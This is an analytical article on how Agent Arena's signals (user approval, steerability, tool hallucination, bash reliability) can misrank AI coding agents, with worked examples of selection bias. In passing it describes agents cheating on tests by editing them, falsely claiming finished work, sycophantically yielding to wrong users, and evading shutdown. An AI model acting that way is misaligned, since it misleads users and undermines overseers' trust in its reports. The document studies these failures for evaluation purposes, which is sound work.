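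Agreement between the task success and user approval signals is weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from the same person in the same session. If the user hasn't noticed a mistake, it won't show up in either signal.

The launch post also doesn't specify how Arena scores a task when the user neither praises nor complains. Suppose two models each handle 100 tasks. Users of the first model comment on 20 tasks, and praise outnumbers complaints in 15 of them. Users of the second comment on 30, and praise outnumbers complaints in 20. If Arena excludes tasks without comments, the first model wins by 75% to 67%. If it counts them as failures because praise doesn't outnumber complaints, the second wins by 20% to 15%.

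Arena's descriptions have changed slightly since launch. In the launch post, users mark a task as a success or failure, while the help page, updated on 8 October 2026, describes confirmed success as how often users confirm that the task is done. A user in a hurry might well agree that a mediocre page is done. Arena's changelog records no new definition of either approval signal between launch and 26 October.

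Arena announced another update to its signals and definitions on 18 November. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) listed a signal called Task Completion alongside praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability, and no longer listed confirmed success. The index page doesn't define Task Completion, which could refer to at least two measures. It may be confirmed success under a new name, in which case it still depends on users who click. Or a labeller (a language model or rule that reads the trace) may decide whether the agent finished, which would reduce the problem of silent users but make the score more vulnerable to the labeller's mistakes.

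Whichever it is, Task Completion ranks coding agents differently from the index as a whole.

| Model | Rank on the Coding Index | Rank on Task Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 8 | 5 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 18 | 10 |

The top three models are 158 points apart on the index but 12 points apart on Task Completion. If the two scales are comparable, most of Claude Fable 5.2's lead comes from the other signals. This matters to a buyer because Fable 5.2's median cost was $33.11 per task, compared with $8.38 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored slightly higher on Task Completion.

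### Users who never click

When an agent finishes a task, Agent Mode asks the user to give feedback to continue or to choose "keep working". A user who already has her file and nothing more to ask has little reason to do either. Neither the launch post nor the help page reports what share of tasks users rate. In the OpenHands study, users rated about 5% of interactions, but that platform had a different interface and different users.

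Equally good models can look very different when some users don't click approve or disapprove. Suppose models A and B each succeed on 60 of 100 tasks, and users are satisfied exactly when the task succeeds. For each model, half of the dissatisfied users click disapprove. Half of A's satisfied users click approve, but only a quarter of B's do, perhaps because B finishes quickly and people take their files and leave.

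| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that truly succeeded | 60 | 60 |
| Approvals | 30 | 15 |
| Disapprovals | 20 | 20 |
| Tasks with no click | 50 | 65 |
| Recorded success rate | 60% | 43% |

The 17-point gap comes entirely from who clicked. Let $s$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of satisfied users who click approve, and $d$ the share of dissatisfied users who click disapprove. Then

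$$\frac{\text{approvals}}{\text{disapprovals}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{a}{d}.$$

Both models have 1.5 successes for every failure. For A, $a/d$ is 1, so the recorded ratio of approvals to disapprovals is correct, at 1.5. For B, $a/d$ is one half, so the recorded ratio is 0.75.

A low rating rate is therefore harmless if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click. Even if they aren't, the models are still ranked correctly as long as $a/d$ is the same for all of them. If $a/d$ differs between models, the ranking can be wrong, and neither random assignment nor more sessions can correct that.

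If we assume nothing about the users who gave no rating, Model B's true success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 80%, because its 65 unrated tasks could all be failures or all be successes. If users rated only 5% of tasks and approved 70% of those, the range would be 3.5% to 98.5%. The extremes are implausible, but a reader who doesn't know what share of tasks users rated can't tell how much of the score depends on assumptions.

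Publishing the share of each model's sessions that users rated would at least show which models' ratings to be suspicious of. Arena could also predict the missing ratings from other features of the session, as the OpenHands team did. This works only if users who gave no rating resemble those who did in otherwise similar sessions. If people with urgent deadlines are harder to please and less likely to leave a rating, and the trace doesn't show the deadline, the prediction will be wrong.

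File downloads may also indicate task success. Arena's changelog entry for the launch lists them among the behaviours it measures, but they were not one of the five signals in the ranking. Users made about 31 downloads per 100 tasks during the week covered by the launch post. A download by a user who never clicked approve suggests that the file was worth having. But people also download files to check whether they work, and an agent that only answers a question produces nothing to download.

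### When approval and correctness come apart

Suppose the bakery owner asks for a market report to support a loan application. The agent produces a well-presented report that puts growth in local bread sales at 40%, when the true figure is 4%. She reads it, writes "this is exactly what I needed" and approves it. The report also passes an automatic test that checks for the requested headings. The mistake is discovered only when the bank checks the figure, and by then the session has been scored as a success on both her approval and the test.

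Users may also disapprove when an agent correctly refuses a request. If the owner asks for a forged hygiene certificate, the agent should decline, and she may well disapprove and complain. Random assignment gives every model about the same share of such requests, but the scoring is still unfair to models that refuse them. If 2% of rated tasks are of this kind, a model that always refuses them and gets disapproval would score 2 percentage points lower on confirmed success than an otherwise identical model that always complies and gets approval. A fixed benchmark can avoid this by marking refusal as the right answer.

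Users may also mark an agent down for honestly reporting failure. If the owner asks the agent to recover a photo that no longer exists, even the best possible answer will disappoint her. If the agent falsely claims to have restored the photo, she may approve its work before she opens the folder.

Some successful tasks look like failures because the user leaves early. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why her till software crashes and to write a repair guide. Halfway through, the agent mentions that the disk is full. She deletes some files, the till works, and she closes the tab without expressing approval. A test that checks for the finished guide would also mark the task as failed. An agent that reveals the useful part early may lose more ratings this way than one that saves it for the end.

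Approval also depends on the user's expertise. Suppose an agent builds an online order form that lets any visitor read other customers' orders by changing a number in the web address. A novice places a test order, sees the right total and approves the form. A programmer reads the code and rejects the form. Both judge honestly, but the novice considers only what the form does on the screen, while the programmer also considers what could go wrong.

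The ranking of two models by approval rate can depend on the share of users who are experts. Suppose novices approve 80% of model A's work and 70% of model B's, while experts approve 30% of A's and 60% of B's. If 80% of users are novices, A leads by 70% to 68%. If half are novices, B leads by 65% to 55%. A software company should care much more about the experts' judgement, but a single approval rate mixes it with the novices'.

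Arena has compared how chat models perform on general and expert prompts. This helps only a little, because the expertise a prompt calls for doesn't reliably show how well the user can judge the response. A novice can paste in a difficult question from someone else, and a programmer who asks for a simple order form can still spot a security hole in it.

### What a passing test leaves out

Automatic tests avoid some of these problems. Their results don't depend on a user who may get tired, rate the agent too generously or leave before the end, and they can include security checks that a novice wouldn't think of. But they check only what they were written to check. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found that tests can reject correct solutions and pass incomplete ones.

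Even a complete test of what a program does can miss reasons to reject the code. The maintainers of a shared software project decide which changes to accept and have to work with the code afterwards. They may turn down a working fix because it duplicates an existing function, ignores the project's conventions or is too convoluted for anyone else to repair. A benchmark that runs only the tests would still count the task as solved.

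Agents can also pass a test by cheating, for example by editing the test or finding the answer in a file they weren't supposed to open. The success rate then depends on how the evaluator scores those runs. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as passing, 50% if it counts as failing, and 62.5% if the evaluator excludes those runs. Excluding them assumes that the agent would have done as well on those 20 tasks as on the other 80, but it may have cheated because it couldn't solve them.

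In Agent Mode, merges could provide a measure closer to a maintainer's judgement. When a user connects a GitHub repository, the agent delivers its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the user can review and merge into the project. Merging is a bigger commitment than clicking approve, because the user's project then depends on the code. Arena doesn't list merges among its signals. But a novice can merge code without understanding it, and merges would cover only users who connect a repository.

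### Checking facts separately from preferences

Arena's own chat rankings provide some of the clearest evidence that popularity and correctness diverge. On 14 July 2026, Arena added an optional factuality adjustment to Text Arena and Search Arena, which rank models from paired votes. The adjustment doesn't apply to Agent Arena, but it shows how rankings change when the answers users voted on are checked for factual accuracy.

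Arena takes a random sample of battles, breaks each response into individual claims, and keeps the claims that someone could check on the web, such as "the current US president is 82 years old" but not "the president is doing a good job". AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels.

The response with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. If $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ are the averages for the two responses, the outcome for A is

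$$y_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\bar p_A-\bar p_B)/T}},$$

where 0.5 is a tie and 1 a complete win. The constant $T$ controls how much a given gap matters. Arena sets it so that the factuality outcomes vary as much as the human votes do. With a $T$ of 0.1, chosen here only for illustration, a response averaging 90% would score about 0.73 against one averaging 80%.

Arena then looks for one set of Bradley–Terry strengths that fits both the votes and the factuality outcomes. Apart from a small technical penalty, the fitting procedure minimises

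$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}},$$

where each $L$ measures how badly the strengths fit that kind of outcome. The weight $w$ is 25% by default. At 0%, only the votes count, and at 100%, only factuality does.

The audit covered more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 Text Arena battles and 40,000 Search Arena battles. Arena judged 87% of the Text Arena claims and 89% of the Search Arena claims to be true. Text Arena responses averaged five claims, and if errors were independent, a response with five claims would be entirely correct only about half the time. A response with ten claims, close to the Search Arena average, would be entirely correct about 31% of the time. Errors probably cluster in particular responses, so the real shares of entirely correct responses should be higher, but a user who approves a long answer is often approving at least one false claim.

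Most of the models that people liked best lost points as the weight on factuality rose. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed flat, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed flat. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Most open-source models also fell, with Mistral Medium 3.5 among the exceptions.

Human preference scores rose over time for nearly every provider, but only OpenAI's factuality improved steadily alongside them. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models were still its most factual in July 2026, so a buyer who followed only the votes would have seen steady progress from Google and missed that its newer models were no more accurate.

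Across models, preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. It should have been much stronger if votes mainly measured correctness, but some of the weakness comes from how Arena defines factuality. A model that makes few claims can score well on factuality while being of little use, because Arena never penalises a response for making no claims. When only one response makes checkable claims, it ties if they are true overall and loses if they are false overall.

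Averaging also gives every claim equal weight. If the bakery owner's loan report contains 39 correct claims and one seriously wrong growth figure, its factuality is 97.5%. A rival report with two slightly wrong dates among its 40 claims would score 95% and rank lower. And if the false figure came from the owner's private sales records, no web search could check it. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* likewise excludes statements about the conversation itself, such as an agent's claim that it ran tests when it ran none.

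It isn't clear how far the chat results apply to agents. Someone who asks an agent for a program can run it and notice if it crashes, a check that chat voters often lack. But someone who receives a 30-page report has more claims to verify than a chat voter does, and probably less patience for verifying them.

### Why user judgement still matters

The best reason to ask users is that they know what they wanted. The bakery owner knows that her regulars are elderly and need large type, and that the proposed logo looks too much like the one across the street. An outside marker wouldn't know either fact unless the owner had written it down. Users also discover what they want while they work. The owner realised she wanted a price table only after her first message, so a test written from that message would have accepted a page without one.

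Many tasks have no answer key. Planning and brainstorming, image and video work, and document creation together made up almost 30% of Agent Mode tasks in the launch week. An evaluator can check whether a poster has the right date on it, but whether the poster is good depends largely on the user's opinion.

Arena's choice of a 25% weight reflects this argument. Its help page describes the factuality check as very pedantic. Arena expects people to prefer a short answer that is entirely true over a detailed one that is 90% true only when the stakes are extremely high. That seems right for a list of marketing ideas but wrong for a tax return, where the user may not know which 10% is false. Arena says it checks facts partly because people increasingly trust models on subjects outside their own knowledge.

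User approval is much better evidence that the work suits the user than that it is correct. Its value as evidence of correctness depends on what the user can check before approving the work. A business owner can see at once whether her web page lists Monday as a closing day, but not whether its order form leaks her customers' addresses.

Asking users again later would catch some of what their first rating misses. A month after the session, the owner would know whether customers could read the page and whether the bank had accepted the report. But few people would answer, and those with bad results might be the most likely to, which brings back the problem of missing ratings. Models also change so quickly that a score based on month-old outcomes could describe a model that users have already replaced. An evaluator could reduce both problems by sending a small random sample of finished work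 to experts straight away. The experts could check the code and the figures, but they would still have to ask the owner whether the logo looks too much like that of the business across the street.

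## Steerability: what happens after a user corrects the agent

The bakery owner's final click records that she accepted the page, but not that she had to ask for changes first. Agent Arena tracks such corrections with a separate signal called steerability. As defined at launch, it applies when a user corrects the agent during the work, for example with "no, do X instead". The correction counts as successful if the user accepts the agent's fix, and as unsuccessful if the user rejects it or gives up.

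Arena's help page adds that the agent has to succeed in its next response. The response succeeds if the user accepts it, builds on it or redirects the agent, and fails if the user rejects it or it makes no progress. It is harder to score a response when the user leaves without replying. Suppose users correct an agent in 40 tasks, then accept the fix in 24, reject it in 6 and leave without replying in 10. The agent's steerability is 85% if everyone who left was satisfied and 60% if they had all given up. The launch post doesn't explain how Arena distinguishes satisfied users from those who gave up.

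Steerability measures how an agent responds to corrections, not how well it follows the first instruction. An agent that misses half of the opening request can still get a perfect steerability score if it fixes each omission when the user points it out. Accepting a correction counts as steerability only if the correction is right. Giving in to a user who is wrong is called sycophancy here.

Corrigibility, a term from AI safety research, means accepting human oversight, modification or shutdown, even when this stops the agent from finishing its task. An agent could rebuild a price table ten times without objecting and still try to get around a shutdown. A stop button in the interface is also a weak test of corrigibility, because the harness can halt the model whether or not the model cooperates.

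### How often people correct agents

Arena reports that Agent Mode users tighten control after the first response, but it gives no rates. The first response may have disappointed them, but users who like a draft will also give narrower instructions, because they now have something specific to react to.

Better figures are available for coding. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Yet a language model that rated all the sessions gave 87.5% of them a success score of at least 50 out of 100, so users may correct an agent often even when its work mostly succeeds. The developers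 were early adopters, and many were what the study calls "expert nitpickers", so people who ask Agent Mode for a poster may push back much less.

Experience also affects how people intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Experienced users also more often let the agent run without approving each action, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance and so rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks.

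A high interruption rate is therefore weak evidence of a bad agent, and the same model could get more corrections over time simply because its users have gained experience.

The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The studies cover different users and periods, which may explain the difference. How often an agent asks matters for steerability because a good question can prevent a mistake, and under the launch definition an agent got no credit for making a correction unnecessary.

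Users may also have to make the same correction twice. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports interviews with 12 people who had used coding agents for over a year. They wanted to intervene at particular steps without losing the good work around them, and they had to repeat similar corrections. Suppose the bakery owner tells the agent that she closes on Mondays, and it fixes the page. An hour later it makes a poster listing her as open on Mondays. She corrects it again, and it fixes the poster. The launch definition would count both corrections as successes.

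### A better model with a lower score

Suppose models A and B each handle 100 tasks. Users correct A only on hard problems, but they correct B mostly for simple slips, such as a misspelt heading.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correction | 5 | 40 |
| Corrections the model resolved | 2 | 30 |
| Steerability, launch definition | 40% | 75% |
| Errors left unresolved | 3 | 10 |

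B scores 35 points higher than A although it leaves more than three times as many errors. Random assignment doesn't prevent this because it only makes A's 100 tasks similar to B's 100, while the score compares A's 5 corrected tasks with B's 40. The models influenced which tasks were corrected, because users only correct an agent after seeing its work. This bias, called post-assignment selection, comes from comparing only sessions in which something happened that the assigned model influenced.

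In the notation of potential outcomes, let $C^A$ be 1 if the user would correct model A in a given session, and let $Y^A$ be 1 if A would then resolve the problem. The launch definition compares

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^A \mid C^A=1] \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}[Y^B \mid C^B=1].$$

The two models' averages come from different sets of sessions. A fair comparison would use only the sessions where users would have corrected both models, but nobody can identify those sessions, because each one shows what happened with only one model.

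Suppose 5 of B's 40 corrected tasks are hard ones like A's, and the other 35 are slips. If B resolved 1 of the hard tasks and 29 of the slips, its success rate on hard tasks would be 20%, half of A's 40%. If B instead resolved 4 of the hard tasks and 26 of the slips, its rate on hard tasks would be 80%, twice A's. B's overall score is 75% in both cases. More sessions would narrow the confidence interval around that score but wouldn't show which case is true.

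Counting unresolved errors per task avoids the problem. Agent A leaves 3 per 100 tasks and agent B leaves 10. This comparison uses every task, so random assignment still keeps it fair. However, the count misses errors that the user never notices, and it combines the ability to avoid mistakes with the ability to fix them when asked.

### Arena's revised definition

On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the signal for this reason. It acknowledged that the old score gave error-prone models extra opportunities to succeed and did not count work that needed no correction. According to Arena, users correct the newest frontier models less often than others, and the old score did not reflect this advantage. The new version evaluates every agent turn that Arena can judge and gives repeated corrections more weight than a single one that the agent resolves at once.

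The changelog doesn't give the formula, but a simplified version shows the effect. Suppose each task begins with one response, each correction leads to one more, and a response counts as good unless the user objects to it. A has 95 good first responses and 2 good fixes, or 97 out of 105 (92%). B has 60 good first responses and 30 good fixes, or 90 out of 140 (64%), so A now leads.

But this score depends little on how A handles corrections. A would have scored 90% if it had resolved none of its 5 corrections, and 95% if it had resolved all of them. Weighting repeated corrections more heavily would widen that range, but most of A's score would still come from work that nobody corrected. The revised signal is better at showing which agent needs less supervision, but the name "steerability" fits it less well. A buyer whose requirements change often would learn more from two separate numbers,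 the corrections per task and the share of them that the agent resolved.

Some selection bias may also remain, because Arena scores only the responses it "can judge". If it judges a response by the user's next message, it can't judge the last response in a session. A model whose users tend to leave after one response would then have a much smaller share of its responses scored.

### Giving every model the same correction

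To measure only how agents handle corrections, an evaluator could give every model the same one. For example, a session could be saved just after an agent has listed the wrong price for a cake and the user has pointed it out. Each model would continue from there several times, and a script would check the price and the rest of the page. The comparison would then not depend on which errors each model tends to make. However, each model would start from a mistake it might never have made, and the original user would not be there to judge the result.

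In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took an approach partway between this and live sessions. They rebuilt 109 coding tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions and had a language model play each original user. After each agent turn, the simulated user either stays silent or sends a message, for example to redirect the agent or add a requirement. The messages follow the original user's intentions, but their timing depends on what the agent has done, so an agent that makes no mistakes should get no corrections.

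Wu and colleagues report the correctness of the final code separately from the number of corrections. Stronger agents generally finished more of the work correctly and needed fewer corrections, which supports Arena's remark about frontier models. These results don't prove that stronger agents respond better to any given correction.

A simulated user could also make one agent's task easier by forgetting a requirement. To check for this, the team measures recall (the share of the original requests that the simulator conveyed) and precision (how well its messages kept to the original scope). It combines them into a score of 0.7 × recall + 0.3 × precision. Recall counts for more because a missing request changes the task. The tasks are also a narrow sample, since the team could rebuild fewer than 1% of the recorded sessions, and those had to involve code it could run and check locally.

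### When the user is wrong

Suppose the agent builds an order form that charges £23 for two £10 cakes, including £3 for delivery. The owner forgets about delivery and tells the agent that the total should be £20. She will probably accept the form if the agent changes the total, so Arena would record a successful correction. An agent that explains the charge instead succeeds only if she agrees. If 10% of corrections are wrong and users reject half of the agent's valid explanations, an agent that defends correct work would score 5 points lower on the launch definition than an otherwise identical agent that always gives in.

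Agents seem to give in often. Arena found that they sometimes push back against users but rarely hold their ground. Usually they "bluster", Arena's term for sounding firm and then giving in under further pressure. Suppose the owner insists on £20 twice. An agent that gives in immediately gets one success out of one. An agent that blusters gets one out of two, because she rejects its first reply and accepts its second. An agent that holds its ground both times gets none out of two. These scores rank the agents in the reverse order of how well they served her, since the first agent gave her a wrong total without any warning. The same scores would have ranked the agents correctly if she had been right about the price.

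Bluster is not one of the leaderboard's signals, and Arena has not published its rate or how often the agents were right before they gave in. An agent should change its mind if the owner adds that delivery is now free, because she has given it a new reason. Bluster is evidence of sycophancy when the agent was right and the user only repeats her demand. An evaluator has to check who was right, as well as who gave in, to tell these cases apart.

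### When the user changes the goal

Users sometimes redirect an agent that has made no mistake, as when someone asks for a blue page, sees it and writes "make it green instead." In Anthropic's study, 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. Another 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections, a group that mixes the agent's errors with facts the user hadn't yet supplied. A further 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying sessions by hand for privacy reasons.

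*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, has a more explicit rule. Its labeller counts a message as pushback if the user corrects the agent, refuses its work, stops it early or changes the approach because of what the agent did. Giving the next step doesn't count, and neither does adding information that the agent couldn't have had. By this rule, the bakery owner's remark that she closes on Mondays isn't pushback, because she had never told the agent, though an evaluator with a looser rule could count it.

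The rules can give opposite results. If the agent fixes a page and the owner replies "let's try a different layout", the fix would count as a success under the rule on Arena's help page because she redirected the agent. *SWE-WhatIf* would count her message as pushback if the agent's work had prompted the change. These choices matter more under Arena's revised definition, where a labeller who mistakes a change of mind for a correction can lower the score of a response that did exactly what the user had asked. This could lower scores most for a model whose impressive first drafts give users new ideas.

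### When the fix breaks something else

An agent can make the requested change and still damage other work. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures this for language models that rewrite text. It scores a text on several dimensions, such as reading difficulty and formality, and treats the user's goal as a point in the space of those scores. The steering error is the distance between that point and the model's text. Part of the error is miscalibration, which is too much or too little change in the requested direction. The rest is side effects, which are changes the user didn't ask for.

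Suppose a user wants a text to be 4 points easier to read and equally formal. The model makes it 3 points easier, a miscalibration of 1 point, and 2 points more formal, a side effect of 2 points. Since the two errors are at right angles, the total error is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}$, or about 2.2 points. A user who checks only reading difficulty would see the 1-point shortfall and miss the larger side effect.

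The study found that side effects were common even in strong models. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts, reduced the steering error but didn't eliminate the side effects. The study tested text rewriting, which is much simpler than maintaining a website, so it doesn't show how often agents break things. But an agent maintaining a website can break more things, which leaves the user with more to check.

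If the bakery agent fixes the price table but breaks the order form, the owner may accept the table without opening the form. Under the launch definition, this counts as a success. If she later finds the broken form and the agent repairs it, that counts as a second success, so the agent gets more credit than if it had broken nothing. The revised definition removes that advantage, but only if she notices the damage and reports it. With a planted correction, the evaluator can catch the damage without her by testing the order form before and after the agent changes the table.

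## Tool hallucination and recovery from errors

Some of an agent's mistakes appear in the trace whether or not the user notices them. When an agent requests a missing tool or mistypes a command, the trace records the error message it gets back. At launch, Agent Arena based two of its five signals, tool hallucination and bash recovery, on such errors, so neither signal depends on user feedback. By late November 2026, Arena had replaced bash recovery with a different measure, and its ranking of coding agents did not list tool hallucination.

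### Calling a tool that doesn't exist

A harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. To use one, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name in one field and the inputs, called arguments, in another. The harness looks up the name, runs the tool and returns the result. In the launch week, Arena recorded calls to eight tools: `bash`, `write_file`, `web_search`, `read_file`, `fetch_page`, `list_files`, `ask_user` and `generate_image`.

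If the agent called a tool that didn't exist, Arena marked the task as a failure on this signal. This can happen when the agent invents a plausible name, or writes the request so badly that the harness reads a garbled string as the name. Part of the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, can also end up in the name field. Many other mistakes with tools don't count as failures on this signal.

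| What the agent does | Example from the bakery's website | Tool hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a tool | Calls `resize_image` to shrink a photo | Yes |
| Puts stray text in the name field | Calls a tool named "first I should save the page" | Yes |
| Gives a real tool wrong arguments | Uses `read_file` on a price list that isn't there | No |
| Picks an unsuitable tool | Searches the web for prices the owner has uploaded | No |
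| Invents a program in bash | Types `shrink-photo cake.jpg` on the command line | No |
| Invents a result | Reports a test on a phone that it never ran | No |

An agent can invent a program as well as a tool. If it calls a nonexistent program through `bash`, the mistake counts as a failed command rather than a hallucinated tool, because `bash` is a real tool. Bash received 45% of all tool calls in the launch week, so there were many opportunities for this mistake.

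The signal also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does. After calling `resize_image`, a tool that doesn't exist, the agent can read the error, shrink the photo with a bash command and finish the job, and the owner would notice only a short delay. A valid `write_file` call that overwrites her customer list does far more damage, but the signal doesn't include it. A good score shows that the agent keeps to the tools it has, which is a much narrower skill than using them well.

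### Why thorough agents can score worse

One bad call is enough to fail a task, so agents that make more calls have more chances to fail. If each call independently has a probability $p$ of naming a nonexistent tool, a task with $n$ calls fails with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the failure rate is 1% for a task with 10 calls and 9.5% for one with 100. Claude Opus 4.7 made 448 tool calls in one of the launch week's longest sessions, in which it built a website of sports broadcasts. If they had all belonged to one task, the probability of failure at the same error rate would have been 36%.

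This signal can penalise an agent for checking its work. If one model makes 5 calls per task and another makes 20 because it tests everything, the second will fail about four times as many tasks by this measure, even with the same error rate per call. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the number of calls depends on the model. Counting errors per call would remove the penalty, although an agent could then lower its rate by making unnecessary calls.

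An agent can't hallucinate a tool in a session where it makes no tool calls, and almost a quarter of launch-week sessions had none. The launch post doesn't explain whether these sessions counted as successes or were excluded from the calculation. If they counted as successes, a model could improve its score by answering from memory when it should have searched the web.

### How a harness can prevent the error

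Constrained decoding can nearly eliminate invented tool names without improving the model. A model writes text one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model sets the probability to zero for any token that can't be part of a valid tool name, then picks from the rest.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each tool name is a single token. The model is about to change one line of the bakery's page and assigns 60% probability to `edit_file`, which doesn't exist in this harness, 30% to `write_file` and 10% to `bash`. Once the software blocks `edit_file`, the remaining probabilities become 75% for `write_file` and 25% for `bash`. The signal improves because the agent can no longer hallucinate a tool, but if it uses `write_file` as though it were `edit_file`, it may replace the whole page with a single line.

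A harness could also accept `edit_file` as another name for a real editing tool, or reject the bad call and have the model try again. In the second case, the score depends on whether the trace keeps the rejected attempt.

Although all models in Agent Arena's launch ranking worked in the same harness, the signal doesn't measure the model alone. A model trained mostly with an `edit_file` tool may produce that name more often than a model trained with Agent Mode's names. Companies serving the models may also differ in whether they block invalid names. Reasoning text in the name field could come from serving software that separates the model's reasoning from its tool request in the wrong place. Comparisons based on random assignment would include all of these effects in the model's measured performance.

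The available tools can also vary between sessions. If the harness offers Gmail tools only to users who have connected an account, the same Gmail call would be valid for one user and a hallucination for another.

An evaluator could measure the underlying quality more directly by removing a tool the task seems to need. If the owner asks for a logo and `generate_image` has been removed, the agent could reasonably draw one with code or explain that it can't make images, among other options. An agent that falsely claims to have made a logo fails the test, even if the harness blocks every invalid tool name.

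### Counting the commands to recovery

Arena scored bash recovery only when a command failed through the model's fault. It counted the bash calls that followed until one ran without an error, with fewer calls earning a better score, and added a penalty if the agent gave up. In the launch week, sessions that used bash averaged about 18 commands each.

Software can apply a rule like this using exit codes. A command that finishes returns a number, normally 0 for success and something else for an error. But this number can mislead an evaluator. The search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be the desired result. When a command pipes the output of one program into another, bash by default returns only the last program's code, so an earlier crash can go unnoticed.

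The following log records an invented session on the bakery's website. The third column shows how a simple program might apply the launch rule, and the fourth shows the judgement of someone who understands the work.

| Command | Result | Launch rule | Agent's mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the page | Wrong folder | Error, count starts | Yes |
| 2. Build it from the right folder | Syntax error in the agent's code | Error, count at 1 | Yes |
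| 3. List the files with `ls` | Works | Recovered after 2 | No |
| 4. Build the page again | Same syntax error | Error, count starts | Yes |
| 5. Build it after fixing the code | Works | Recovered after 1 | No |
| 6. Search for the old Monday hours | No match, as hoped | Error, count starts | No |
| 7. Test for a bug the owner reported | Test fails, which confirms the bug | Error, count at 1 | No |
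| 8. Repeat the test after fixing the bug | Test passes | Recovered after 2 | No |
| 9. Check the prices, piped into `tail` | The check crashes, but `tail` works | No error | Yes |

The program counts three recoveries, averaging 1.67 commands each. The agent actually corrected the folder with its next command, but it needed three more commands to fix the syntax error, because listing the files repaired nothing. The search and the first test were good work. The program did not detect the crash in the price check, which was a real failure that the agent never fixed.

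On 12 October 2026, Arena acknowledged that its old rules had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures and had sometimes missed errors hidden by pipes. The rules had also counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the original problem.

### Giving up, and counting retries fairly

The penalty for giving up affects the ranking, but the launch post doesn't say how large the penalty is. Suppose one model always recovers in two commands, while another recovers in one command 90% of the time and gives up in the other 10%. If giving up counts as 5 commands, the second model averages 1.4 and ranks first, but if it counts as 20, the second model averages 2.9 and ranks second. The models tie at 11.

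An agent may also stop using bash for a good reason. If a command to download a page fails, the agent can switch to `fetch_page` and get the same text. If the owner's website needs a password, the agent should stop guessing and use `ask_user`. In both cases the agent runs no further successful bash command, so a program that checks only bash commands would count both as giving up.

Arena reported every signal in percentage points, but neither the launch post nor the help page explains how it converted a count of retries into a percentage. The choice of formula can affect how models compare. If model A always takes two commands to recover, and model B takes one command in half of cases and three in the other half, both average two. Scoring each recovery as 1 divided by the number of commands would give A 50% and B about 67%. A score that fell by the same amount for each extra command would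 make them equal.

The most serious flaw was post-assignment selection, which also biased the original steerability signal. A careful model may fail only on hard problems, which take longer to fix. In this example, each model handles 100 sessions of 18 commands each.

| | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a simple mistake, fixed in 1 command | 0 | 45 |
| Sessions with a hard problem, fixed in 4 commands | 5 | 5 |
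| Average commands to recovery | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Failed commands in all sessions | 20 | 65 |
| Failures per 100 commands | 1.1 | 3.6 |

The careless model scores much better on bash recovery because its 45 simple mistakes bring down its average, even though it is no better at hard problems and produces more than three times as many failed commands.

### Failures per command

On 12 October, Arena renamed the signal Bash Reliability and began to measure failures per bash call. Sessions in which every command works now count in the model's favour, so the careful model would score better. A language model replaced the old rules for labelling commands. It takes into account each command's purpose and outcome, the cause of any error, and whether the same command also fixed it. In the invented log, a perfect labeller would find four failures in nine commands, a rate of 44%.

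The new signal no longer measures recovery directly. Slow recovery still lowers an agent's score when each retry fails, but an agent can now score better by giving up. An agent that fails three times and succeeds on the fourth attempt has three failures in four commands, while one that stops after the first failure and runs three unrelated commands that work has one in four. The changelog doesn't mention a penalty for giving up under the new method. Buyers who need persistent agents would also have to look at task success.

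The failure rate per command also depends on how an agent divides its work. If a job has five steps and the agent makes one mistake, running each step separately takes six commands, one of which fails, for a failure rate of 17%. If the agent puts all five steps in one command, that command fails and a second one finishes the job, for a rate of 50%. An agent could also lower its rate by listing files between steps, because those commands almost never fail, though they don't advance the job.

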